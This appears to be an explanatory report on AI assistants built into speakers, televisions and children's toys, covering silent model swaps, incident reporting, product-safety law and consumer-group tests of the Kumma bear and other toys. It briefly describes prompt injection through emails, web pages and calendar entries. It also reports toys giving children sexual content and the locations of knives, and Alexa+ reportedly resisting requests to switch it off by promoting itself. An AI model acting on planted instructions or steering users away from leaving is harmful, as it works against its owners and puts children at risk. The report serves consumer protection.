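# AI built into consumer products by default: failures, remote changes, incident reporting and product-safety law

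## What changes when AI is built in and switched on

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to the text it receives. Most people first used one as a chatbot, on a website or in an app they had sought out. Manufacturers now build assistants based on these models into speakers, televisions, cars, toys, phones and computers, and some add them by software update to products that people bought years earlier. An owner who only wanted a speaker or a television gets the assistant too, often already switched on.

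An AI function is *default-on* when it stays active unless the owner refuses it or turns it off. Up to three companies provide such a function. The *device maker* puts its brand on the product, and regulators usually treat it as the manufacturer. The *assistant provider* runs the assistant inside the product. The *model developer* trained the language model that the assistant uses. One company can fill all three roles, but they are often split between companies.

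### From the microphone to the reply

Amazon has been bringing Alexa+, the language-model version of its Alexa assistant, to Echo smart speakers already in people's homes. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, described a real request in a talk at an Amazon conference. Kazuya published a machine transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Rupanagudi has a dog called Daisy and a camera near her food bowl, and asked Alexa for an alert on any day when nobody has fed her by noon.

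The speaker first compares incoming sound, on the device itself, with the acoustic pattern of its wake word, usually "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, no audio goes to the company's servers until the pattern matches or someone presses a button. After a match, a light turns blue and the speaker sends a recording that begins a fraction of a second before the wake word. The speaker can also detect a match by mistake. The British version of the page, *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy*, calls this a "false wake" and explains that a second check on Amazon's servers catches some of these mistakes.

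Amazon's servers turn the recording into text. Other software adds facts about the household, such as its time zone and its cameras, and a *system prompt*, which is a set of standing instructions to the model that the user normally never sees. In Alexa+ these instructions cover the assistant's identity, what customers are likely to ask, and the tools available. The model's output then has to name the right tool (for Daisy it might be reminders, notifications or the calendar) and specify what to look for, by what time, how often, and whom to alert. Luu Tran, an engineer on the project, called picking the tool probably the most important and most difficult step, because the system can hardly recover from a wrong choice. Filters check the text going into the model and the text coming out, and then the speaker answers.

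When Amazon launched Alexa+, it said the assistant routes each request to one of several models, including its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered* quotes an Amazon executive who was asked how much of Alexa+ is Claude. The executive replied that the company always starts with its own technology and called Anthropic an important partner.

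Amazon makes the Echo, provides its assistant and is one of the developers of its models. Other products can involve more companies. According to *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, Alexa+ also works in products from Bose, Sonos, LG, Samsung and BMW. A driver may be using a BMW dashboard, Amazon's assistant and Anthropic's model together. Apple makes the iPhone and runs its assistant, but Google and Apple announced in January 2026 that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026).

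### The parts that can change

Each stage in Daisy's request is a separate piece of software, and somebody can alter one while leaving the rest alone.

| Part | Where it usually runs | Who can change it | What a change can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device software | On the product | Device maker | Wake-word detection, settings, buttons |
| System prompt | Server | Assistant provider | Tone, refusals, use of tools |
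| Filters | Server, sometimes the product | Assistant provider | Which requests and replies get through |
| Routing | Server | Assistant provider | Which model or tool handles a request |
| Model | Server or product | Model developer supplies versions; assistant provider picks one | Potentially every reply |

Some of these changes are harmless and under the owner's control. Alexa+ offers four personality styles, from "Brief" to "Sassy", which Amazon says change the assistant's tone but not its capabilities. Replacing the model, called a *model swap*, is a much bigger change. Tran told the conference that Amazon's cloud service made it easy to swap the underlying model "on the back end at runtime whenever we needed to".

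Changes reach the product by two routes. An *over-the-air update* installs new software through the product's network connection, so the product usually has a new version number afterwards. A *server-side change* takes place on the provider's computers and installs nothing on the product. After such a change, a smart speaker can give different replies even though its hardware and installed software are the same as the day before. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call such a change a *silent update* when it materially affects behaviour and nobody discloses it.

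Whether a model runs on the device or on a server therefore matters to anyone trying to work out what changed and when. Many products use both. Apple describes five models in its 2026 generation. Two run on the device. The larger of these has 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time so that a phone or computer can run it. The other three run on servers, and the most capable of them uses Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. An iPhone owner could keep the same on-device model for months while the server models behind the same Siri button changed.

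### How far "on by default" goes

Defaults can be sorted into four grades by how much choice they leave the owner: the feature is applied and can't be reversed, applied but reversible, offered by a prompt, or off until the owner looks for it.

Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, appeared on LG television sets from 2022 and 2023. Engadget's *LG quietly added an unremovable Microsoft Copilot app to TVs* found that the app could be hidden but not deleted. After complaints, LG replied that the icon was only a shortcut to a web page and promised to let owners delete it, according to Engadget's *LG will let you delete the previously unremovable Microsoft Copilot shortcut*. A shortcut is a milder change than an assistant built into the set, but owners had no say in whether it was added. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, are a clearer case of AI that users cannot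 remove. Knutsson (2026), in *How to get rid of unwanted AI on your phone*, found no permanent off switch, only workarounds such as adding "-AI" to a search.

Removing or turning off built-in AI may take some effort. Owners of Windows 11 computers can uninstall the Copilot app, but Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint has a separate switch in each program, and each switch applies to only one computer, according to Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life*, a guide from the British consumer group Which?. It may also be unclear what a switch controls. In October 2026 Microsoft was testing a switch for on-device AI in its Edge browser, but Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI*, could not establish exactly what it turned off.

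A prompt lets the owner accept or refuse a function before it starts. In 2026, Apple began showing one before certain AI features send data to Google's servers (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*). A function with a prompt is on by default only if it starts when the owner does not respond. Even when the owner has to accept, consent may be poorly informed. Recall, a Windows feature that saves snapshots of the user's activity, stays off unless the owner accepts it during set-up, but Morgan warns that people easily agree without realising what it does.

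Features that are off by default get less attention. For example, an Echo speaker can detect the sound of breaking glass or a smoke alarm, but only if the owner turns this on.

A function can move from one grade to another. In iOS 18.1 and 18.2, Apple asked iPhone users for permission before enabling Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. From iOS 18.3, Apple enabled it automatically, 9to5Mac reported, citing Apple's release notes. The next small update switched it back on for people who had turned it off, according to heise's *iOS 18.3.1 and macOS 15.3.1*. Accepting one function can also turn on another. When an owner joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word and so changes when the speaker records.

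### Rare faults and shared faults

Building an assistant into a product increases the number of conversations, and therefore the number of rare failures. For example, if a company had 4 million speakers in use, each held 2 conversations a day, and one conversation in a million produced a harmful reply, there would be 8 million conversations and 8 harmful replies a day, or about 2,900 harmful replies a year. A tester who tried 1,000 conversations before launch would have had about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. To have a 95% chance, the tester would need roughly 3 million conversations.

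This gap between testing and use also exists for real products. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use handle billions a day. Their method relies on the fact that a model can give different answers to the same question. For each test query, they estimated the probability of a bad answer, even where none had yet appeared, and then extrapolated from the worst few queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful, but a tenfold error in either direction in the invented company's failure rate would mean anything from fewer than one harmful reply a day to 80. The method also assumes that test queries resemble real ones, and a four-year-old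 may not talk to a toy the way a tester does.

So far, the faults in this example have been unrelated. Around 8 occur each day, and chance alone would push the count above 20 on only about one day in ten thousand. Suppose instead that one bad update raises the rate to one conversation in 2,750 for a single day. The company would then have all of the 2,900 harmful replies on that day.

The total has not changed, but people can do much less about it. A helpline with staff for eight complaints receives thousands. A household with a second speaker has no backup, because both give the same bad answer. If the fault concerns medicine doses, poison centres receive a year's cases in an afternoon. If other brands use the same assistant, their customers have the fault too. However, thousands of identical failures are easier to spot than eight scattered ones, and the provider can reverse them all with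 one more change. This helps only if the harm is reversible and complaints reach the company that controls the faulty part.

Tran's account of building Alexa+ shows how fixing one bug can cause others. Engineers kept adding examples to the model's instructions to fix individual bugs, and accuracy fell. Listing the lights in a house helped with requests about lights but made requests for music go wrong. Tran compared this to squeezing a balloon. These problems arose during development and did not harm customers, but every customer would have received the same instructions.

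### What product-safety law expects

Product-safety law developed mostly around products that do not change after they leave the factory. Before sale, the manufacturer assesses the product's risks and, for many kinds of product, checks it against technical standards. Once products are on the market, public bodies called *market surveillance authorities* check for dangerous ones. Companies must report dangers they learn of, and an authority can order them to fix a product, withdraw it from shops or recall it from people's homes.

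Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) is one such body. According to its annual report, it led the response to more than 103,000 dangerous tumble dryers in 2025/26. Such a dryer stays dangerous until someone repairs or removes it. OPSS (2026) found that consumers most often respond to a recall by returning or exchanging the product. Exchanging a speaker would not fix a fault on a server, because the new speaker would connect to the same assistant. Responsibility also splits by type of product. The OPSS database of risky goods leaves out vehicles, food and medicines, according to CTPA's *OPSS Annual Delivery Report and Product Safety Database Report 2024/2025* (2025), so a talking car and a talking toy fall to different officials.

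The regulator, OPSS, has known for some time that products can change. Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services' *Update on OPSS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research* (2024), which OPSS commissioned, lists "mutability" among the features of AI that could lead to harm. It uses the OECD's distinction between an AI *incident*, which has caused harm, and an AI *hazard*, which plausibly could. The research found few of either. The OECD's monitor held four British entries under consumer products between December 2017 and June 2024, and none involved the household goods studied. This is weak evidence of safety, because the monitor draws on news reports and the research ended in September 2024, before Alexa+ existed. By July 2025, OPSS itself saw growing evidence of non-physical harm, such as privacy violations, but still little of physical harm (*AI's Evolving Role in Product Safety*, 2025).

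The law is least suited to non-physical harm, at least in the United States. Steinberg (2025), in *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products, And Out of Regulatory Reach*, argues that American rules sort technology into products, services and apps, but a talking toy is all three. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal product regulator, looks for physical hazards such as sharp edges. Steinberg writes that it has no framework for judging how a toy's conversation affects a child.

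### Where the harm could come from

Built-in assistants create several risks that are smaller or absent with a chatbot on a website. Errors can affect people who never chose the product, such as a child given a toy, a visitor in a kitchen or a passenger in a car. Steinberg adds strangers whose voices a wearable device records. One faulty update can affect every home at once. Similarly, a change by an assistant provider or model developer can alter how the device maker's product behaves, perhaps before the device maker has tested it.

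In *prompt injection*, an outsider places text in an email, a web page or a calendar entry, and the assistant reads it during an ordinary task and treats it as an instruction. The potential harm is greater when the assistant is built in. Viticci (2026), reviewing the rebuilt Siri in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, counts its ability to draw on personal information and act inside the phone's own apps as an advantage. An attacker who gets an instruction through could try to use the same access.

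Misuse can also come from inside the household. Everyone in a home may talk to one Echo, but the recordings and transcripts belong to an Amazon account, and whoever controls that account, such as a partner or parent, can review them without any technical skill. Cameras used to check whether anyone fed a pet can also show who came home and when.

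## Home assistants replaced by remote update: Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Since late 2025, Amazon and Google have been replacing the voice assistants in speakers that people already own. Amazon moved some customers to Alexa+ without asking them, but let them switch back. Google asks each household before switching it to Gemini for Home, the successor to Google Assistant. A household that accepts cannot switch back, and in August 2027 Google will retire the older assistant for everyone.

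### Alexa+: switched on first, with a way back

In January 2026, subscribers to Amazon Prime reported on Reddit that Amazon had told them it would upgrade their Alexa to Alexa+ automatically, at no charge, and confirm by email afterwards. According to Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026), members apparently had no way to refuse in advance. Anyone who preferred the old assistant had to wait for the upgrade and then say "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus".

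Some people seem not to have seen the message. Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, describes people who noticed the upgrade only when Alexa's voice or answers changed, and who then looked for a way to opt out. The new assistant appeared on all of a member's Echo speakers, Fire TV devices and Fire tablets.

Some members also had trouble leaving Alexa+. In posts that Ticong collected, it ignored the exit command or answered by explaining the benefits of the upgrade. One member who switched back to the old Alexa complained of a flood of adverts and returned to Alexa+. Nobody has measured how often any of this happened. Requiring owners to ask the new assistant to remove itself is a design weakness, because an assistant that misunderstands requests for music may also misunderstand a request to leave.

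In November 2026, users could still switch back from Alexa+ to the older Alexa, at least in Germany. Martin Thalberg, who has several Echo devices and mainly wants them for lights, timers and the radio, did so after an irritating week, as he recounts in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026). It is unclear how long this option will last. In its American launch announcement, revised in September 2026, Amazon (2026) explains how to join by voice but not how to leave, and does not promise to keep the older Alexa running.

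### Gemini for Home: a choice with an end date

Google announced its replacement home assistant in October 2025 and promised, in *Gemini for Home*, to bring it to every speaker, smart display, camera and doorbell it had made in the previous decade. Early access to the voice assistant began in the United States on 28 October (Alexander, 2025, *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant*). The oldest speakers covered, from 2016, get most functions but not Gemini Live, a paid feature that allows longer conversations without repeating "Hey Google".

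Early access to the assistant covered all of Canada by March 2026 and reached 16 more countries in April, including Britain, France, Japan and Australia, according to Google's (2026) release notes, *What's new in Google Home*. Germany followed in June, bringing the total to 20, including the United States and Mexico.

Owners have to accept the switch to Gemini in the Google Home app. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, one person's acceptance applies immediately to everyone in the home, and also to compatible devices the household adds later. A device that is not yet compatible will switch automatically once it becomes compatible.

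In a customer Q&A in late 2025, Google's product chief for home devices wrote that the upgrade was optional "at this time" (Kattukaran, 2025). A year later, Google announced that it would retire Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027 (quoted in Schenck, 2026). It was still calling the replacement "early access" at that point.

Amazon delivered Alexa+ already switched on, but owners could go back to the old assistant. Google lets owners choose whether to accept Gemini for Home, though they can't reverse the change once they do, and from August 2027 anyone who refuses it will have no Google voice assistant at home.

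### Which model is answering

Amazon has disclosed little about the models in Alexa+. Its launch announcement doesn't give versions for the assistant's Nova and Anthropic models. An owner who reads it cannot tell which model handles a given request, or whether that model has changed since last month.

Google's release notes are more informative, though their detail varies. The table lists the entries from March to June 2026 that mention a change to the models behind the voice assistant.

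| Date in 2026 | What Google announced | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Factual answers now use "more recent Gemini Models" | Which models |
| 13 April | Tuning to reduce errors such as playing the wrong artist | Which models, and any side effects |
| 5 May | A move to Gemini 3.1, already complete | Which version it replaced |
| 27 May | "A number of model updates" for speed and reliability | Which models, and what changed in them |
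| 8 June | "Model upgrades" together with changes to infrastructure | Which models, and what changed in them |

Google gives a version number only for the May swap. 9to5Google's *Gemini for Home voice assistant gets Gemini 3.1 upgrade* (2026) reports that the same model was then the "Pro" option in Google's chatbot app. Because Google announced this swap, it was not a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. The vaguer entries disclose that something changed, but an owner could not tell from them why an answer was different. Google warns that it writes the notes with Gemini's help and that they may need correcting. None of the five entries describes a way to delay the change or keep the earlier model.

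An owner can check which assistant a device is running, but not which model. One method on Google's help page is to look at the names of the available voices, which are colours, such as "Red", for Google Assistant and plants, such as "Pothos", for Gemini. These names would not change with a move to Gemini 3.1.

### Wrong animals and phantom people

The best evidence of faults concerns cameras. For paying subscribers, Gemini can describe what a Nest camera has recorded, so an alert reports a courier leaving a parcel instead of "motion detected". A reviewer for The Verge had the cameras monitor the family at home for 72 hours and called the descriptions "mostly accurate". In Ars Technica's *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*, Gemini repeatedly mistook the reviewer's dogs for deer. Correcting it helped, but it later reported a deer that was "probably" a dog. It also sent an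 alert about a person in the family room when the room was empty.

Each test covers one household, so neither gives an error rate. But Google has since described similar faults. In December 2025 it said it had improved how the cameras tell cats from dogs at a distance and how the daily summary describes people it cannot identify. Since June 2026 owners have been able to give Gemini their pets' names and species, partly to reduce such mistakes.

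In May 2026, Google began letting camera descriptions trigger other devices. An owner can type "raccoon near trash bin" or "kids walk up to door" and choose what happens when the camera detects it. A wrong description, which previously caused at worst a misleading alert, could now switch something on. In its instructions for testers, Google warns people not to rely on these triggers for safety, security or anything urgent, and adds that they may take a minute or so. The warning is sensible, but an owner who types "car door left open" is probably using the trigger for security.

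Since November 2026, the cameras' descriptions can also include sounds such as breaking glass, footsteps and sirens, according to *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026). This requires the more expensive subscription and a camera with audio recording turned on. The same update improved the zones that owners draw to limit false alerts, but only on the newest wired cameras.

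### Alarms, timers and slow lights

Google has acknowledged some of the assistant's own faults. In November 2025 Kattukaran gave customers an example of an error worth reporting, in which someone asks for an alarm at 5pm and Gemini sets it for 5am. On 5 May 2026, six months later, Google announced that it had resolved mix-ups between morning and afternoon. Such a fault can be serious for people who use alarms to remember medicine.

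Kattukaran had also assured customers that Gemini could perform all the same actions as Google Assistant, but the release notes suggest that this was not reliably true. In March 2026 Google listed repeating alarms and snoozing as fixed, and in late May it reported fewer cases in which Gemini wrongly said it could not play music or control lights.

New faults kept appearing as Google fixed old ones. In September 2026 Gemini Live could pick up its own voice on some speakers and mistake it for the user's. Users reported crashes, repeated replies and duplicate timers, which Gemini set after picking up its own confirmation. Google acknowledged the bug and began rolling out improvements (Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?*). Two months later it fixed a fault in which Gemini lost track of which lights it had just turned off, and another in which it said nothing was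 playing when asked to stop the music (Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*).

It is harder to judge whether the new assistants are slower than the old ones. In April 2026 Google announced that it had made commands for lights and plugs up to 1.5 seconds faster, so some of these commands must have taken longer than that before. But Google published no comparison with the old Assistant. Complaints of lag with Alexa+ come from users, and some other users found it more capable than the old Alexa.

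*I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) describes the switch in a household with both Google devices and other brands. Most devices carried over, but one cheap smart plug stopped working altogether. A JBL display stayed on the old Assistant and still controlled the home, but it failed to understand general questions more often than before. Grush warns owners of Sonos speakers to wait, because the switch can completely break some of Sonos's own commands. He also found that Google's speakers had a rocky start but "improved dramatically" after updates in late November, and he recommends the switch to people who own only Google devices. This is one person's experience, though it is more specific than most complaints. In *Poll* (Walker, 2026), several readers refused to call Gemini an upgrade, but these were people who chose to comment on a shutdown.

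### Who gets the children's version

An assistant for the whole household has to identify the speaker to determine which topics are allowed. By default, Google filters Gemini's replies to guests on sensitive topics. Adults can extend the filter to everyone or turn it off, but children with registered voices always get filtered replies. A child without a registered voice presumably counts as a guest, and so would get unfiltered replies if an adult turned the filter off.

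On 11 May 2026 Google loosened Gemini's safeguards for adults but kept its protections for younger users. Google's example was a margarita recipe, which the safeguards had apparently blocked. The change may well have been an improvement, but it shows that Google can alter which topics users can discuss with every speaker in the programme by changing the filters on its servers.

In late May 2026, a home with a supervised child account could not join early access to Gemini for Home. Google seems to have lifted this restriction since. Its help page, which includes Germany and therefore dates from June or later, lists work accounts as unsupported but does not list child accounts. Google would in any case need to lift the restriction before August 2027.

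### Televisions and ovens

Google has made a similar change to its television products. In late 2025 Gemini was available on one TCL television, and Kattukaran announced that it would come that winter to the Google TV Streamer, a small box that connects to a television. Google later told owners that Gemini was "now rolling out" to the Streamer. This goes further than LG's Copilot shortcut, because Gemini answers questions and follow-ups through the television itself.

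Owners can start controlling an appliance through a chatbot without any update to the appliance itself. In March 2026 Google added commands such as "Preheat the smart oven to 350°" to Gemini for Home, which let owners with a compatible oven and a Google speaker start the oven through a language model. The oven's maker would have had nothing new to install or test on the appliance, and might learn of the new use only if Google told it.

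### Who should decide

The strongest reason for automatic updates is security. In March 2026, for example, Google released a security update for its Nest Wifi Pro router. Many owners would probably never install such a fix by hand, and a weakness in a router puts everyone who uses it at risk. Security is a much weaker reason for replacing an assistant, because Google could release the router fix without changing anybody's assistant.

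The companies could reply that an assistant needs security fixes too. Attackers have found ways to give Gemini instructions through calendar entries, and an assistant that nobody maintains would keep whatever weaknesses it had. The companies would have to patch every old version still in use and test it with thousands of lights, locks and plugs. Google calls its plan for a single assistant on all its devices the "One Voice Experience". It made a similar argument some time ago when it turned off little-used features of the old Assistant, telling customers that investing in the underlying technology required tradeoffs (Google). Customers who refused Gemini could therefore still lose features that their speaker had when they bought it.

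However, both companies have shown that they can run two assistants at once. Google will have done so for 21 months by August 2027. Yet a household that tries Gemini today cannot return to the old assistant, even though Google still runs it in other homes. Supporting the old assistant forever may be unreasonable, but that does not explain why households cannot switch back now. When a customer asked about switching back, Kattukaran said it was not possible and gave no reason.

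The companies also argue that the new assistants are better. Google's launch post gives the example of turning off every light except those in the office, which the old Assistant could not do in one request. Amazon reports that people interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as they did with the old Alexa. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure comes from an early-access programme that millions of people had asked to join, and because repeating a failed request also adds to the count. Even if the new assistants are better on average, they can still be worse for Thalberg, who wanted a remote control for the house and already had one that worked.

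The option to return to the old version also helps with safety. When a server-side change introduces a fault in every home at once, households can switch back instead of waiting for a repair. During the six months of wrongly set alarms, a household on Gemini could only check each alarm or buy another clock, while an Alexa+ owner with a similar problem could have tried the exit command. If many people switch back in the same week, the company also gets an early sign that something is wrong.

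Rolling back an update can restore old security holes along with old functions. A company could reduce this risk by continuing to patch the previous assistant and offering it for a limited period, perhaps a year. This would not help an owner whose Alexa+ became worse after a model swap, because the exit command restores the old Alexa rather than an earlier version of Alexa+. Amazon's announcement describes no way to choose between models.

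## A toy whose model was changed: the Kumma bear

Owners of a talking teddy bear called Kumma could pick its language model from a menu on a website, a choice that Alexa+ does not offer. FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold the bear for $99 with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default. In November 2025 an American consumer group published conversations in which the bear discussed sex in detail and told researchers where to find knives. By the end of that month OpenAI had cut off FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy had stopped selling the bear, changed its software and resumed sales.

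### An hour with a teddy bear

The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund has published an annual survey of dangerous toys for four decades. For the 2025 edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), it bought four toys with chatbots. One could not hold an internet connection, so the group tested the other three: Kumma; Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; and Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the AI model of the same name.

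The researchers set the user's age to 5 on Miko 3 and Grok, but Kumma had no age setting. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in longer sessions of ten minutes to an hour. A toy could answer the same question differently each time, so they present the replies as a sample. They don't say how many conversations they held, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

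In short exchanges, all three toys usually avoided answering questions about sex and drugs, though Kumma tended to give some information first. Kumma answered more readily about dangerous objects, telling the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also recommended asking an adult. Miko 3 said where to find matches and plastic bags, and Grok said only where to find plastic bags.

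Kumma did much worse in longer sessions. When a researcher raised a sexual topic, the bear explained it, added explicit ideas unprompted, and asked which of them the user would like to explore. The researchers had introduced the word "kink", and they accept that a child is unlikely to ask such questions that way. But a child would not need to ask for most of what followed, because the bear supplied it. Grok kept to its limits even in long conversations. Miko 3 forgot almost everything between prompts, which probably made it dull to talk to but left little room for a conversation to drift.

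OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows. A few people found the fault in Kumma by talking to the bear for up to an hour, not by running the millions of test conversations that a one-in-a-million failure would require. FoloToy could have done the same before selling the bear.

Parents had little chance of finding it. FoloToy gave them no record of their child's conversations with the bear. Curio provided full transcripts. Miko provided a weekly summary, but it showed 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. None of the toys alerted parents when a conversation turned to a worrying subject.

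### GPT-4o and Mistral in the same bear

Kumma was running GPT-4o when it gave the sexual replies and said where to find the knives and pills. The researchers also switched the bear to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and asked how to light a match. It gave four steps in the tone of a bedtime story, then warned against playing with matches alone.

Landymore attributes the answers about knives and pills to Mistral in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. Murray and colleagues attribute them to the default GPT-4o setting, and theirs is the better account because they ran the tests.

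The tests do not show which model was safer. Murray and colleagues do not report asking both models the same questions, and a single reply about matches is little evidence of how Mistral would have handled an hour of talk about sex. Still, both models gave answers that no toy should give a small child, which suggests that the fault lay partly in the safeguards FoloToy had or had not put around the model. Unlike some competitors, the company did not claim on its website to have built strong safeguards.

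A menu of models also makes testing harder, because testing only the default does not show how the other models behave. Parents have no obvious way to know which model suits a four-year-old. The other two toys had no such menu, but their makers were also vague about which models they used. Curio's privacy policy listed OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that might receive a child's data, but did not link either to a specific model. Miko's packaging and product page did not name a model.

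### Off sale and back again

PIRG released its findings on 13 November 2025. A day later OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to the news story *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and promised a company-wide safety audit. Its statement described only a temporary halt to sales, though some headlines called this a recall.

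The halt was short. FoloToy resumed sales after what it called a "full week of rigorous review", and announced that it had improved its filters and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system. Two news reports then gave different accounts of what the bear was running:

- Landymore looked at FoloToy's menu of models and found two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. It seemed that OpenAI had let FoloToy back in.
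- The news agency AFP, in eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, reported that FoloToy's website described Kumma as using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

Both could be correct. A menu shows which models an owner can select, and Landymore could not establish which one was the default. Coze is a platform for building chatbots, so its name does not identify a model. FoloToy may also have changed suppliers between the two checks. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI answered Landymore's questions, and FoloToy had not replied to AFP when its story appeared. It is still unclear which model a new bear used when sales resumed, or whether OpenAI formally lifted the suspension. No one has reported what happened during the suspension to bears that families already owned. They may have stopped talking or kept talking using another company's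 model.

The changes seem to have worked. In December PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks, and Combs (2025) reports that PIRG linked the improvement to changes FoloToy made after its audit. Landymore suspects that replacing GPT-4o accounts for most of the improvement, whereas FoloToy emphasised its filters. No published test separates the effects of the two. If Kumma is safe only because of its current model, it could become unsafe again when FoloToy replaces that model. Filters that work well on their own would give some protection with any model.

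### Who was able to act

FoloToy mentioned its cloud system, which suggests that it repaired Kumma through a change on its servers, without altering the bear itself. A later change there could undo the repair just as easily.

OpenAI, the model developer, acted within a day, but no product regulator is known to have acted on the bear. The AFP and Futurism accounts of its withdrawal and return mention none, although a regulator could have contacted FoloToy privately. A consumer group was therefore the first outsider known to have checked the toy, and a supplier, OpenAI, imposed the first known penalty.

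A supplier's suspension can force a toymaker to change models, but it cannot ensure that the new model is safer. FoloToy already offered Mistral and could turn to Coze, so it could keep a chatbot in the toy without OpenAI. OpenAI's suspension also came late. The company told PIRG that it monitors how companies use its models and offers them tools for detecting harmful content, but there is no sign that its monitoring had caught Kumma before PIRG did.

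OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it lets toy companies build products on them if those companies keep minors safe. In March 2026 PIRG reported that it had found more than 20 toys powered by ChatGPT, and that the major AI companies asked a toy developer for little more than an email address and a credit card (da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*). If access is that easy, the AI company's real check on a toy comes after children have started using it.

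### A second year of tests

PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two did especially badly: the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a plastic toy that Alilo markets for children as young as 3. Both gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match, while the bunny told researchers where to find bleach, batteries and plastic bags.

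As with Kumma a year earlier, the filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. Wingfield (2026) adds in *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* that some failures emerged during imaginative role-play. This is a serious gap because many children play pretend with stuffed animals.

Several toys have now been through PIRG's tests in both years, so it is possible to compare them.

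| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma | Discussed sex at length; gave locations of knives, pills and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Alilo bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers | Did so again |
| Miko 3 | Sometimes discouraged the user from leaving | Did this less often; owners could turn the chatbot off |
| Curio's Grok | Recorded everything said nearby while switched on | Still listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |

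PIRG published bad results for both Kumma and the bunny, and each company promised a review. Afterwards Kumma passed and the bunny failed again, which PIRG could find out only by retesting both. The announcement of a review is therefore poor evidence that a toy is fixed. Kumma's good result applies only to the software it had during those tests, and a parent who buys one later has no easy way to check whether the software is still the same.

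The 2026 tests also found a privacy fault in the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet. It unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in a "Minor Mode" that was supposed to prevent new photos.

Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media and technology for families, reached a harsher verdict from a smaller sample. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". A week later, the group advised parents not to give AI toys to children aged 5 or under, and to be extremely cautious for ages 6 to 12 (Common Sense Media, 2026).

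Miko 3 was in both groups' samples, and PIRG had found its safeguards fairly strong. The two findings are compatible, because Common Sense Media judged AI toys as a type of product and counted risks to privacy, attachment and child development as well as bad answers. Three toys are a small sample from which to judge every AI toy. But some of the concerns, such as a small child's attachment to a machine that claims to be a friend, would remain even if the filters never failed.

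### Retailers step in

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged within days of the 2026 report (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). On 23 November more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed them to be safe. The groups and experts had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 while giving its age range as 16 to 18.

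By 3 December, Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, including Miko, Curio, GoLabs and Alilo, according to the children's advocacy group Fairplay (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares this to the screening Amazon might normally reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. Walmart told Newsweek that it blocks AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements. eBay had not followed Amazon, according to Fairplay.

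Amazon's removals did not closely follow the test results, since it removed Miko as well as the panda and the bunny. Removing a listing also does nothing about toys that families already own, so the groups asked the retailers to warn past buyers and offer refunds. Nor would it have stopped sales of Kumma in 2025, when FoloToy sold the bear through its own website. Amazon has not published how it will approve toys. Fairplay wants that process to be transparent, and to be useful it would also need to cover what happens when an approved toy gets a new model.

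### What toy standards check

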